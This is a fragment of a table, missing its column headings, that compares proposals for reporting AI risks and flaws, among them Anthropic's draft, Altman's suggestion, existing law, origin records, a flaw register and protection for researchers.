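| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers and their evaluators | Imminent risk of catastrophe | Commerce Department, within 72 hours | Rarely | Small models fall outside |
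| Altman's suggestion | Companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks alone | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Depends on what the model can do |
| Existing law (Bessent and Sacks) | Whoever is liable now | Usually harm | Depends on existing reporting rules | Rarely | No change |
| Origin records | Developers | Training a model | Customers who ask | Helps to trace it | Would help integrators most |
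| Register and identifiers | Nobody, if reports are voluntary | Discovery of a flaw | The public, or affected companies first | Yes | Could cover any model, but descendants are hard to list |
| Protection for researchers | Companies that might sue or ban them | A good-faith report | Affected developers | Yes | Most useful for models that integrators do not publish |
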